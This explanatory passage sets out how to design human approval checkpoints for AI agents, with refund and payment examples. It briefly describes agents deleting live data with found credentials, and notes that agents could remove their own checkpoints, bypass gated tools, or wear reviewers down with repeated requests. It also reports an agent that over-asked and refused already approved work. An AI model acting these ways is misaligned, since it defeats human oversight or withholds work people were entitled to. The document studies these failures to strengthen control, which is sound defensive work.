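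Hiding tools from agents probably prevents many failed attempts. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three example applications 25 times each in the normal way, and the agents attempted 16 actions outside their permissions. In another 75 runs, where every agent could see every tool, they attempted 187. The software refused all of these actions, so nothing went wrong, but repeated refusals waste time.

A tighter permission scope would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where somebody had left a live credential in a file the agent could read. But it can't stop an agent that needs access to refunds from refunding the wrong people. GitLab's *Custom flows* says an automated workflow can never access more than the person who runs it. That limit is sensible, but it still allows a lot if the person is an engineer with access to everything.

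An agent's permissions also tend to grow. In the most common arrangement Wang and colleagues found, users can widen them during a session, for example by clicking "always allow", but can't narrow them. Starting each job with narrow default permissions is safer than carrying over the permissions from the last job.

### Plan approval

A person can accept, revise or reject the plan before the agent has changed anything, when a misunderstanding is easiest to correct. This may partly explain why users reject plans far more often than commands. Wang and colleagues cite research on coding tasks in which clarifying questions improved the agent's success by up to 74% compared with no interaction. They suggest that agents ask these questions during planning, when the user is already thinking about the task.

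Reviewing a plan can't reveal a bug in code the agent hasn't written yet, and the agent may not follow the plan. But the plan can supply numbers for later checks. If the billing agent estimates in its plan that it will issue about 1,000 refunds totaling $15,000, the harness can pause the job at 1,100 refunds or $16,500 without anyone watching. An approver should ask for an estimate even when the wording of the plan looks fine.

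### Delegation to another agent

An agent can start other agents to share the work, or hand a task to one that another company runs. Zhou and colleagues note that operators can add their own checks that run when a new agent starts. A person needs to decide how much access the new agent gets. Luo and Leon-Garcia recommend giving it only the tools and data for its own task, rather than everything the first agent has. For example, an agent that drafts billing emails needs names and amounts but not access to the payment provider.

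Approving every new agent by hand becomes impractical as agents delegate. If each agent started three more, two levels of delegation would add 12 agents and four levels would add 120. Luo and Leon-Garcia instead set limits in advance. In one of their examples, a coordinating agent can start up to three research agents without asking, but acquiring a new tool for fetching web pages requires a reason and a person's approval. This seems the right place to require approval, because a fourth agent with the same narrow permissions adds much less risk than an agent with new permissions.

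### Irreversible actions and the edge of the workspace

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate with two lists of actions, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. Software refuses the actions on the dangerous list, allows those on the low-risk list, and sends anything else to a person. Sending unlisted actions to a person is safe, but it produces a lot of prompts until somebody extends the lists.

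At a checkpoint before a single action, a person decides whether the agent should run that action on that target now. This is a good time to notice that the agent is about to change the wrong database, but a poor time to question the whole plan, because a refusal may waste hours of work. Checking actions one at a time also misses harmful combinations. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that reading a database may be acceptable alone, but reading it and then messaging an outsider may be a leak.

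Even a short list of rules can cause many interruptions. Two of Luo and Leon-Garcia's applications had five review rules each. One paused for review 4.3 times per run on average and the other 9.3 times, in a run of about 32 tool calls. A script approved every request, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered.

A checkpoint at the edge of the workspace covers anything that is about to reach customers, the public or another company. This is an efficient place to check because a lot of work may pass through it at once. It doesn't catch every irreversible action, since some happen entirely inside the company, as at PocketOS, and some of the steps it does cover are reversible, such as deploying a new version of a website.

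Checking what the agent sends is also different from limiting what it can read. The billing agent may need a customer's full payment history to work out a refund, but none of that history belongs in the email. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that software inspect outgoing messages and redact them, return them to the agent for revision, or call a person. In their supply-chain application, the software handled 128 external exchanges, altering 45 and blocking none. These counts don't show whether the alterations were right, but if they were, very few messages would need a person.

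### Review of the finished work, and sampling

When the agent reports that it is done, a reviewer can accept the result, send it back or discard it. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, combines this with plan approval. According to Wang and colleagues, users review the plan, optionally adding comments, and later review the pull request. They can find the agent's misunderstandings in the plan and its mistakes in the pull request. Neither review stops an agent that can change a live system directly, as Replit's could.

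Sampling happens after the work is in use. A reviewer picks cases at random, checks whether the agent handled them properly, and fixes what can still be fixed. The results can also lead to tighter limits on the next job. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refunds went to customers who weren't owed money. A random sample of 50 refunds would include at least one of the 40 about 88% of the time. If only one refund was wrong, a sample of that size would include it 5% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a faulty rule that affects many cases, but it is likely to miss a single serious error.

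### When the agent asks, or an alarm goes off

When an agent stops to ask for a password or to clarify a vague request, the interruption is usually worthwhile. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Agent Framework can also hand over to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a set level. Neither approach helps when the agent is confident but wrong, as the billing agent is when it counts gift subscriptions as duplicates.

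An alarm can bring in a person even when the agent hasn't recognised its own mistake. Luo and Leon-Garcia suggest calling someone when costs accumulate or behaviour across several agents looks unusual. That person then decides whether the job should continue, continue with fewer permissions, or stop. They may be new to the job and need time to understand it, so the harness should pause the agent before alerting them.

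### GitLab's approval step

GitLab's *Approval Human In The Loop Node (HITL)* describes a step that people can insert at any point when they build an automated workflow. The workflow pauses and shows a person what the agent has done and what it plans to do next. "Approve" lets the workflow continue, "reject" ends it, and "modify" keeps it paused while the person gives feedback. GitLab (2026) says the aim is to "keep humans on approval instead of on every intermediate step".

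The "modify" option matters when the work is nearly right, because a reviewer who can only answer yes or no has to accept a small fault or reject all of the work. Wang and colleagues found yes-or-no prompts in several products, including ChatGPT's actions. The most common design adds an option to remember the answer, which saves time by removing later checkpoints. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit the action before approving it.

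In GitLab's first version, the default approver is the person who started the workflow. They know what they asked for, so they can spot a misunderstanding, but they are less likely to notice that the request itself was a mistake. GitLab plans to let workflow authors name other approvers and require agreement from several people. GitLab's *UX Proposal* adds a step in which a group can debate and edit a plan before the agent continues.

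GitLab illustrates the approval step with an invented customer whose payments are failing. The agent needs no approval to look up the customer's contract, the error rates and recent releases, to open tickets, or to test restoring the previous version. An incident commander then chooses between restoring that version and applying a quick fix. After the agent restores the previous version, someone from customer support confirms that the problem is gone before the agent tells the customer.

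Both checkpoints are well placed, since one comes before a change to a live system and the other before a message that nobody can take back. But the evidence at the second is weaker than it looks. The display shows that all 100 test transactions succeeded and that the error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%. If test transactions fail as often as real ones, all 100 would succeed about 90% of the time even at the old error rate. The fall in real errors is more convincing, provided it was measured over many thousands of transactions.

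### Staging

Staging lets an agent fully prepare an action but holds back its effect. The agent can leave an email in a drafts folder or test a database change on a copy. A mail system can hold each message for an hour before sending it, and a database can mark records as deleted but keep them for a month. Until the hold ends, anyone with access can cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible.

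One late review can then replace many early ones. Approving 1,000 refunds and 1,000 emails one at a time, at 20 seconds each, would take about 11 hours. If the agent puts all 2,000 in a queue, a person can check the totals, sort the list and open the odd cases in perhaps half an hour. They may also see problems they would miss when approving items one at a time. One $15 refund to somebody who bought a gift subscription looks ordinary, but 40 in a row suggest that the rule is wrong.

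A team can also limit how many people an action reaches at first. In GitLab's deployment example, the approver can first send a change to a "canary", a small part of the live system that serves few users. After the full release, the agent watches error rates for 30 minutes and restores the old version if something looks wrong. The faulty release in GitLab's payment example affected 1,247 users. A canary serving a random 5% of users would have exposed about 62 of them.

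These arrangements have weak points:

- An undo period protects nobody unless someone looks before it ends. A 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening may run out before anyone opens the queue.
- A test copy may lack the awkward cases. If it contains no gift subscriptions, the rehearsal will go perfectly.
- Other programs may act on staged work. An accounting system might count queued refunds as money already paid.

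A checkpoint's effect also depends on what happens when an approver doesn't respond. GitLab plans to let workflow authors choose, with cancellation as the default and continuing "as if approved" as an alternative. Continuing turns the approval step into an undo period, because the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. That may be reasonable for a draft web page, but it would let refunds go out when nobody is paying attention.

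Where staging isn't possible, the agent may be able to compensate for an action afterwards. Huang and Zhou describe plans in which each step has a compensating action, an idea from distributed databases. Compensating for an action doesn't fully undo it. A company that refunds the wrong customer can charge them again, but the customer sees both transactions and may dispute the charge.

### Spending limits signed in advance

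Some purchases can't wait for a reviewer. Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. For these purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the person decide before the agent starts shopping. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will develop it further.

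AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates, one covering what the agent may buy and another covering the payment. If the person is present, the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs the final contents and price, and the person approves that exact purchase. If the person will be absent, they approve a set of limits instead. The agent later chooses a purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant and the company that holds the payment details each check it against the limits.

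The payment limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for each payment, a total budget, permitted merchants and payment methods, dates, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. In one example, the mandate permits up to $200 at a single merchant for one hour, and the agent uses it after 13 seconds to spend $199. A limit on each payment isn't enough for repeated purchases. Payments of $100 a month would come to $1,200 over a year, but a total budget of $1,000 would block the eleventh payment.

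The document is also inconsistent about units. It defines the payment range in whole cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. Software that reads a limit of 20000 as dollars instead of cents would set the limit at $20,000 instead of $200.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the screen where a person approves a mandate must not use a language model, and ordinary code must carry out every check. GitLab's design is less strict because approvers can also reply in a comment that an agent interprets. This is convenient, but the agent might take "fine, once the tests pass" as approval.

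AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that if a limit remains unresolved, the merchant or the holder of the payment details can return an error and have the person approve the exact purchase. The protocol thus combines an initial decision about scope with an alarm for cases the scope doesn't settle.

Signed limits can prevent overspending and payments to the wrong merchant, but not a bad choice within the limits. An agent could buy a $199 seat behind a pillar and pass every check. The limits also help only if the other companies handling the payment can read them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to share that information.

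### The billing job with its checkpoints in place

The company in the billing example could arrange the work like this:

| Point in the job | Who decides what |
|---|---|
| Before the start | An engineer gives the agent copies of the code and records, but no access to the live database, payment provider or mail system |
| Plan | A billing employee approves the rule for duplicates and the expected number and value of refunds |
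| Edits, tests and helper agents | Nobody; the agent works freely on the copies |
| Pull request | A second engineer reviews the code, including the script that will change the live database |
| Database change | The same engineer approves one run, after a rehearsal on a copy and a fresh backup |
| Refunds | A billing manager approves the queued list; 20 refunds go out first and the rest a day later |
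| Emails | The manager approves the wording with the list; each email goes out only after its refund succeeds |
| A month later | Somebody checks 50 accounts at random |

The edits don't need approval because they will all be in the pull request. A billing employee should review the plan, since the main risk is misjudging who is owed money and an engineer may not know how gift subscriptions work. That employee should ask to see a few borderline cases along with the rule.

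A separate approval for running the database script is still useful after code review, because the engineer learns only from the rehearsal how many records the script changes. If the plan predicted 1,000 and the rehearsal changed 9,000, something is wrong, even if the code looked good.

Refunds get the most protection because they are the hardest to recover. The first 20 refunds test whether the right amounts arrive, but they test the rule poorly because customers who receive money they aren't owed seldom complain. Reviewers therefore have to make sure the rule is right in the plan and on the queued list. For the same reason, the later check should use a random sample of accounts instead of relying on complaints. With a spending limit like those in AP2, the payment system would also refuse any refund above $20 and pause the queue if the total passed $16,500.

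Because each email follows its refund, the manager can halt the job halfway without leaving anyone with a false promise of money.

This arrangement might take two and a half hours of people's time, including nearly an hour for the later sample, compared with 11 hours to approve every refund and email separately. It also delays most refunds by a day, which matters little to customers who have already waited weeks. If the company had time for only two of these reviews, it should keep the plan and the refund list, because those are the best places to notice a mistake about who is owed money.

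## How is a checkpoint built so that the agent cannot proceed without it?

The billing company could require a manager's approval for refunds by writing "get the manager's approval first" in the agent's instructions, or by setting up the harness to hold every refund until the manager answers. Both methods work when the model follows its instructions, but if it doesn't, as happened at Replit, only the second still stops the refund.

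An enforced checkpoint also has to be the only route to the action. If the payment provider's access key is in a file the agent can read, the agent could bypass the refund tool and send a refund request directly to the provider. The agent at PocketOS used a credential it had found in a file. The key therefore belongs with the software behind the checkpoint, where the agent can't read it.

### An instruction and an enforced check compared

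Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested agents built on seven models with 144 simulated requests, such as paying a staff bonus or deleting a database. Each agent worked under three conditions. In one, its prompt told it to proceed efficiently and not delay. In another, the prompt asked it to avoid guessing unclear details and to make sure the user wanted to go ahead with sensitive operations. In the last, the agent got nearly the same cautious prompt, and software around its tools made three checks:

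- Before a call runs, the software refuses it if a required detail is missing. "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" fails because the company has two Sarahs and the user gave no reason for the bonus.
- A separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the user has explicitly approved the action.
- After the call, the software looks up to five times for the expected result, such as a new entry in the payment ledger, and raises a warning if it finds none.

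In 120 of the requests, the agent should have stopped or raised a warning. In the other 24, the user had supplied every detail and clearly agreed, so the agent should have gone ahead. These are the results for four of the models, in the order no policy, instruction only, enforced checks:

| Model | Stopped when it should have | Went ahead when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 83%, 90% | 79%, 4%, 92% |
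| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 76%, 90% | 29%, 8%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 82%, 91% | 46%, 63%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 63%, 88% | 92%, 83%, 75% |

The instruction made GPT-4o stop more often, but it carried out only one of the 24 requests the user had already approved, because it kept asking for confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures with the same instruction. A company that relies on an instruction would therefore have to retest it whenever it changed models. With enforced checks, all seven models stopped in 87.5–91% of the cases where they should have, although Llama carried out fewer approved requests than it did with no policy.

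The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of enforcement, because the prompt in the enforced condition had an extra instruction not to ask again once the user had said yes. Nobody tested that instruction alone, and it may explain much of the recovery in approved requests. It probably doesn't explain why the agents stopped more often, since it encourages them to go ahead.

There were also only 24 approved requests, which appear to be rewordings of just four originals. The stopping rate includes warnings that came after an action had run, which are useful but too late to prevent it. However, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9–12.5% to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool. If so, few of those cases were harmful actions that got through.

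The confirmation check relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. If a manager instead presses a button that the harness controls, no model has to interpret the answer.

### Shared instructions that tell agents not to ask

Instructions can also conflict. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches its description, and people copy skills widely. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects for lines that reduce human oversight. About 88,000 skills, or one in seventeen, had at least one. Typical lines tell the agent to continue without confirmation, suppress a tool's own prompts, or keep working without checking in. An estimated 70.1% of these lines apply unconditionally, rather than only in a limited setting such as an automated test run.

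Most lines that tell an agent to skip confirmation seem to be written for convenience. An author tires of confirming a harmless step on their own machine and adds a line to skip it, which then reaches people who use the skill for something else. An agent that loaded ten random skills would have a 45% chance of loading at least one such line. Skills that run shell commands or install packages, where a mistake can do more damage, had about 1.8 times the odds of containing one as other skills with a similar amount of text about oversight.

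Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with such lines accounted for half of all the copies. People who edited a copied skill rarely changed its wording on oversight. Correcting the most popular originals would therefore help many users, if they update their copies.

One in seventeen is probably an underestimate. The initial phrase search caught perhaps a third of the relevant lines, although that estimate is very uncertain. The classifier that sorted the results made mistakes in both directions. Sanko and Tian measured what the skills contain but didn't test whether agents obey them.

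If the manager's approval is only an instruction, a skill can cancel it, because both are text in the model's prompt. A skill can't switch off a checkpoint in the harness, but it can still steer the agent towards a route that the checkpoint doesn't cover, which is another reason not to give the agent access to the payment key.

### From the intercepted call to the resumed job

An enforced pause works like this:

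1. The harness intercepts the tool call and compares it with the approval rules before anything runs.
2. It saves the job, including the conversation, the pending call and the work so far.
3. It notifies a named reviewer.
4. It records who answered, when, and exactly what they approved or rejected.
5. It checks that the action is still the one the reviewer approved and that the circumstances haven't changed.
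6. It carries out the action once and lets the agent continue.

Interception can fail without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, a hook can allow a call, deny it, ask a person or postpone it, and if several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the others. But according to Anthropic, if a hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped file path, it normally doesn't stop the call, which goes on to the ordinary permission rules. A setting makes these failures block the call instead, and any hook that guards refunds should use it.

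Updates can break a checkpoint too. A reply in *Hooks*, a thread on the support forum for the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged a bug that had broken the "ask" verdict but not "allow" or "deny". After each update, teams can catch this by sending a test request that the checkpoint should stop.

The rule also has to cover the calls that need review. One code example in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, requires approval for emails with "refund" in the subject line. The example is only an illustration, but under that rule an email headed "Your money back" would go out without review. A rule based on the tool, the recipient and the amount is less likely to miss such an email by accident. The approval requirement should also apply when one agent calls another. According to the JavaScript version of *Human-in-the-loop*, the whole run pauses even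 if the call comes from an agent that the main agent started.

A saved job can wait overnight without a program running. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers store the paused job in a database and reload it later in a different process. For long waits, OpenAI suggests saving a version number with the job. If the team changes the agent before the manager answers, the job can still resume with the version that started it.

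LangChain warns that when a job built with its LangGraph software resumes after a pause, the interrupted step starts again from the beginning. If that step emails a customer and then asks for approval, the customer gets a second email when a manager approves. LangChain advises putting actions that affect outside systems after the pause, preferably in a separate step, or making them safe to repeat.

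LangChain also recommends rereading outside information after a long pause. While a refund waits over a weekend for approval, the customer may get the money back through their bank, and the approved refund would then pay them twice.

### Late answers and edited requests

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a person's answer. That is safe for a refund, but a forgotten request can leave the job stuck for weeks. A deadline fixes this as long as a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. In an unattended Claude Code run, nobody can answer a prompt, so a hook's request for a person's approval can become a denial, and the agent receives the reason.

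Refusing by default suits refunds, because the agent can submit the request again the next day, but it suits some other actions less well. If the agent is replacing a faulty program and its request expires after the old version has been switched off, customers have neither version. The agent should pause for approval before switching off the old version, so that a refusal leaves that version running.

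The harness can also pass an unanswered request to a deputy, who must have the authority to approve refunds and enough knowledge to judge them. If the manager misses one request in ten and the deputy independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred goes unanswered. But they may both be away on the same public holiday, so the request still needs a final deadline, and an approval that arrives after it should have no effect.

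Suppose the manager changes a refund from $15 to $12. The harness should treat this as a new action and apply the rules again, since an edit can also raise an amount above a limit or name a different recipient. Similarly, when a hook alters a call, Claude Code checks the altered version against its permission rules. Where an outside system handles approvals, LangChain says that a changed request needs a new job instead of a rewrite of the original as it resumes. The agent also has to be told about the change, or its email will still promise $15.

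### Approving one exact action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat can fail the first condition, because the agent or someone else with access to the chat may be able to type it. Approval of a whole session fails the second because it is not tied to a specific action.

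European payment rules already apply the second condition to people. When a customer confirms a remote payment, the confirmation code must be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees. If either changes, the code stops working.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that applies this to agents. It runs on a separate machine, holds the credentials, and writes each tool call in a standard form that includes the tool, the recipient, the amount, the session and an expiry time. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of those details change. The reviewer's phone signs the digest. If the agent later submits different details, the gateway refuses to act, because it requires

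digest of the action about to run = digest of the approved action

The gateway runs its own stored copy of the action and marks the approval as used, so nobody can spend it twice.

In scripted tests, attempts to change an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered a session or run, and never succeeded with the gateway. That result follows almost directly from the design, so the audit of ten existing toolkits is more informative. Of the eight toolkits where this could be measured, four allowed the action to be changed between approval and execution, for example by whoever resumed the job. LangGraph was one of the four, because it runs whatever details the saved job contains when the job resumes.

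In five toolkits, an approved action could run twice if someone restored the job to an earlier saved state. Engineers restore saved states after crashes, so this could cause a double refund without an attacker. OpenAI's toolkit rejected altered actions but could still run an approved action twice. These results cover the toolkits' built-in approval steps, and a careful team can add the missing protection.

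Even if an action's wording can't change after approval, its effects may. If an engineer approves "run fix.sql", the agent could still change the file's contents, so the digest should cover those as well. "Cancel the latest job" may refer to a different job by the time the engineer answers, so the harness should replace "the latest job" with a job number before asking for approval.

Even exact binding can't help if the approval screen describes the action misleadingly. Kodathala and colleagues tested only simulated people and language models as approvers, so their study doesn't show how often real reviewers notice a bad request.

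### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

Approval rules are often stored in a settings file, and coding agents routinely edit files. An agent that can edit that file can remove its own checkpoint, perhaps only because the checkpoint is stopping it from finishing the task. Claude Code gives its settings folder extra protection, but the mode that skips permission prompts also skips them for changes to that folder. Anthropic says to use that mode only in an isolated environment.

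The rules are better protected if they are stored where the agent can't change them. Administrators of Claude Code can set central rules that users and projects can't override, and the central hooks stay on even if a user turns off all hooks. Zhou and colleagues point out that keeping policy separate from the code that carries out actions also lets people track versions and audit changes. A company could then require a second person to approve any change to the rules, as it would for the payment code.

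The list of reviewers needs the same protection, because an agent that can add itself to the list can approve its own refunds. Standing permissions need it too. When a reviewer using the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues ticks "allow similar", the gateway writes the new rule itself. The rule can let the amount vary up to a limit and let some of the text vary, but never the recipient. It expires after a set time or number of uses.

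An agent may also win approval by asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven toolkits, and none limited the number of requests in a run. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Floods of requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time against a simulated reviewer who sometimes missed details, so such limits can't make up for an inattentive reviewer.

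### One refund in pseudocode

The checkpoint for a single refund in the billing job could look like this:

```
when the agent calls refund(customer, charge, amount):
    if a detail is missing: tell the agent which one, and stop here
    action  = exact customer, charge, amount and currency
    request = new record with a unique id, action, digest(action),
              reviewer = billing manager, deadline = 24 hours,
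              status = WAITING
    save the job and the request; notify the reviewer; pause

when a person answers:
    if they are not the reviewer, or the deadline has passed,
       or status is not WAITING: ignore the answer
    record their name, the time, the answer and the digest
    if they reject:  status = REFUSED; tell the agent why
    if they edit:    status = REPLACED; open a new request
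    if they approve: status = APPROVED; wake the job

when the job wakes after an approval:
    if digest(action) differs from the approved digest,
       or another refund for this charge exists:
           status = REFUSED; tell the agent why
    otherwise:
           pay(action, payment id = request id)
           status = DONE; give the agent the result

when the deadline passes and status is still WAITING:
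    first time:  reviewer = deputy; allow 24 more hours; notify
    second time: status = REFUSED; tell the agent
```

The payment id is meant to prevent a second payment if the job crashes after paying but before recording the payment. When the job restarts, it sends the same id, and a payment provider that supports such ids returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The check for another refund has to ignore a payment with this id, or the harness would report a successful refund as refused.

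All of this code, the request records and the payment key must be kept where the agent can't change them. The agent can only call the refund tool and wait for a result.

For the queue of 1,000 refunds, the manager can approve one digest that covers the whole list. Adding a customer or changing an amount afterwards would alter the digest and void the approval. Each refund still needs its own payment id, so that if the job crashes after 300 payments, a restart pays only the other 700.

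## How often should an agent stop for a person, and before which actions?

A checkpoint that the agent can't bypass still costs something every time it stops the work. Stopping is worthwhile when

d × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c is the full cost of stopping. The left side is the average loss that one stop prevents.

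Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, a harmful action costs $50,000, and each stop costs $5. A perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of $50 per stop, so a reviewer must catch 10% of harmful actions for the stops to break even. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, saves $6.80 per stop, slightly more than the stop costs. One who catches 5%, the rate among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, saves only $2.50, so reviewer fatigue can make a stop lose money even when the action is just as dangerous.

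A slower review can be better value than a quick one. If a slower review costs $20 and catches 60% of harmful actions, it prevents an average of $30 in losses per stop, for a net gain of $10, compared with $1.80 for a quick review that catches 13.6%.

The cost c of each stop includes the reviewer's reading time, the agent's delay, the reviewer's lost concentration and the harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Twenty seconds of reading by someone who costs $90 an hour comes to 50 cents. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $50 of work, those refusals add about $1 per stop.

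L should include losses to customers and other outsiders, or the company will stop its agents too rarely. But it should include only losses that refusing the action would prevent. If an engineer can restore a deleted file in ten minutes, L is ten minutes of work.

A quick human approval also prevents less loss when an automated reviewer has already checked the command. People in Anthropic's experiment caught very few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, so adding the approval after it would prevent only about 28 cents of loss per stop in this example.

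### How an extra prompt can weaken the others

Suppose an agent takes 20 important actions a day, each with an average expected loss of $50. A fresh reviewer who catches 17% of the harmful ones prevents $170 of loss a day. The company then adds prompts for 60 minor actions, each with an expected loss of $1, and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 5%. Reviewing the 20 important actions now prevents only $50 of loss a day, and reviewing the 60 minor ones prevents $3. The total loss prevented has fallen by $117 a day, and the new prompts also take up the reviewer's time.

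An extra stop therefore has to prevent enough loss to cover its own cost and the loss from harmful actions the reviewer will now miss elsewhere. A sensible way to choose is to rank the agent's actions by expected loss (p × L) and add stops from the top of the list until the next one would prevent too little loss to cover both.

The size of the fall in this example is uncertain because fatigue may not explain all of the drop that Anthropic measured. An experiment on user-written rules, described below, suggests that removing prompts may not restore the catch rate.

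### The chance of harm varies with the work

Few companies can measure p precisely, but a single figure for all of an agent's tasks is certainly wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate from August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs trained models.

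Agents also failed more often on longer tasks. In March, they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October, those rates had risen to 46% and 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

These failure rates can't be used as p, because most failures probably just leave work for somebody to finish. But if one failure in a hundred does $2,000 of damage and a $5 review catches 60% of such cases, the review would prevent an average loss of $2.52 per task for monitoring and $9 for the code, so only reviewing the code would be worth the cost. If a missed problem in a training run wastes a week of expensive computing, though, monitoring may need review more than the code does, despite its higher success rate.

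### When to check during a long task

The formula treats each action separately, but in a long task, a mistake at step 3 can spoil every later step that depends on it. An early check may save more time in rework than it takes, even if nothing dangerous happens. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out where to put checks so that the whole task takes the least time.

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, people usually read the agent's history from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The researchers call this confirm, diagnose, correct and redo.

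Their model calculates the expected time for each possible next check. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j:

```
time(i, j) = confirm(j)
           + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × best(j)
           + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
               P(the first mistake is at m)
               × [ diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m)
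                   + redo(m to j) + best(m−1) ]
```

Here best(j) is the shortest expected time to finish the task once everything up to step j is verified. If the user finds a mistake at step m, only the steps before m count as verified, because the agent's second attempt could also be wrong.

The solver works backwards. There is always a check at the end, and once the final step passes, no time remains. The solver can therefore find the best plan from the second-to-last step, use that to find the best plan from the step before, and continue back to the start.

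The published example has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Once step 4 has passed a check, the only remaining option is to check after step 5. That takes one unit, plus a 15% chance of spending two more on diagnosing and redoing the step and then repeating the check, for an average of 1.53 units. Once step 3 has passed, the user saves time on average by checking only after step 5, which takes 2.39 units, instead of after each of the two remaining steps, which takes 3.06.

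Continuing back to the start puts the checks after steps 2 and 5. The formula gives these averages:

| Schedule | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Check after every step | 9.0 units |
| Check after steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |
| Check only at the end | 9.7 units |

(The totals leave out the agent's first run and the time to explain corrections, which are the same for every schedule. The paper's walk-through fits its formula only if "starting at state 3" means that the agent is about to run step 3.)

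The early check is worthwhile because there is only a 49% chance that the first two steps are both right. If the user then finds that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the best schedule changes, and the next check comes after step 3.

In a simulated 16-step task, the model put checks after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it used only the check at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, it put more checks there.

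Suppose a task has 16 equally reliable steps and one mistake ruins the result. If an agent succeeds at one kind of work 79% of the time, each step succeeds about 98.5% of the time, which is close to the point where a final check is enough. If it succeeds at another kind 25% of the time, each step succeeds about 91.7% of the time, and checks along the way still save time.

### Testing the schedule on 48 people

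Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with checking only at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each did every kind of task with both ways of checking. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them.

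| | Change in time with scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Shopping, 8 steps | −17.4% |
| Image editing, 12 steps | −7.5% |
| Overcooked, 16 steps | −15.6% |
| Mistake early in the task | about −29% |
| Mistake in the middle | about −2% |
| Mistake late in the task | +4.5% |

Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. People spent more time confirming in total, though each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. They saved more time than this added, because they spent less time diagnosing mistakes and redoing work.

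The 13.54% figure may not apply to ordinary use. Every task in the main comparison contained a mistake, but an agent with the assumed success rates would complete about a third of such tasks without one, and extra checks would only add time to those. On the other hand, the researchers spread the mistakes across the task, while in practice more first mistakes would come early, which favours the scheduled checks. In the image-editing task, the assumed rates put about 46% of first mistakes in the first third and 22% in the last.

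The study also didn't compare the model with a simpler schedule, such as checking every four steps. In simulations, the model did only slightly better than the best policy that placed checks at random, which used about the same number of checks. Getting the number of checks roughly right may therefore matter more than placing them exactly, at least when all steps are equally reliable.

The model's biggest weakness for safety is that it assumes users always judge correctly (d = 100% in the formula above). But in the earlier study of eight people, participants missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. A missed mistake does more damage than a wasted check because the model then treats the steps before that check as verified. Anyone who later diagnoses a bad result will start the search at a step after the one that caused it.

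The model also suits a task only if its result is clearly right or wrong, mistakes carry forward, and users review the history in order because they don't know the task well. An expert might jump straight to the faulty step, as two experienced Overcooked players did.

Time is also the only loss in the model, and a minute of waiting for the agent counts the same as a minute of reading. The agent was running for about 78% of the time in the study. People who do other work while they wait lose less when the agent has to redo something, so they should probably check less often than the model recommends.

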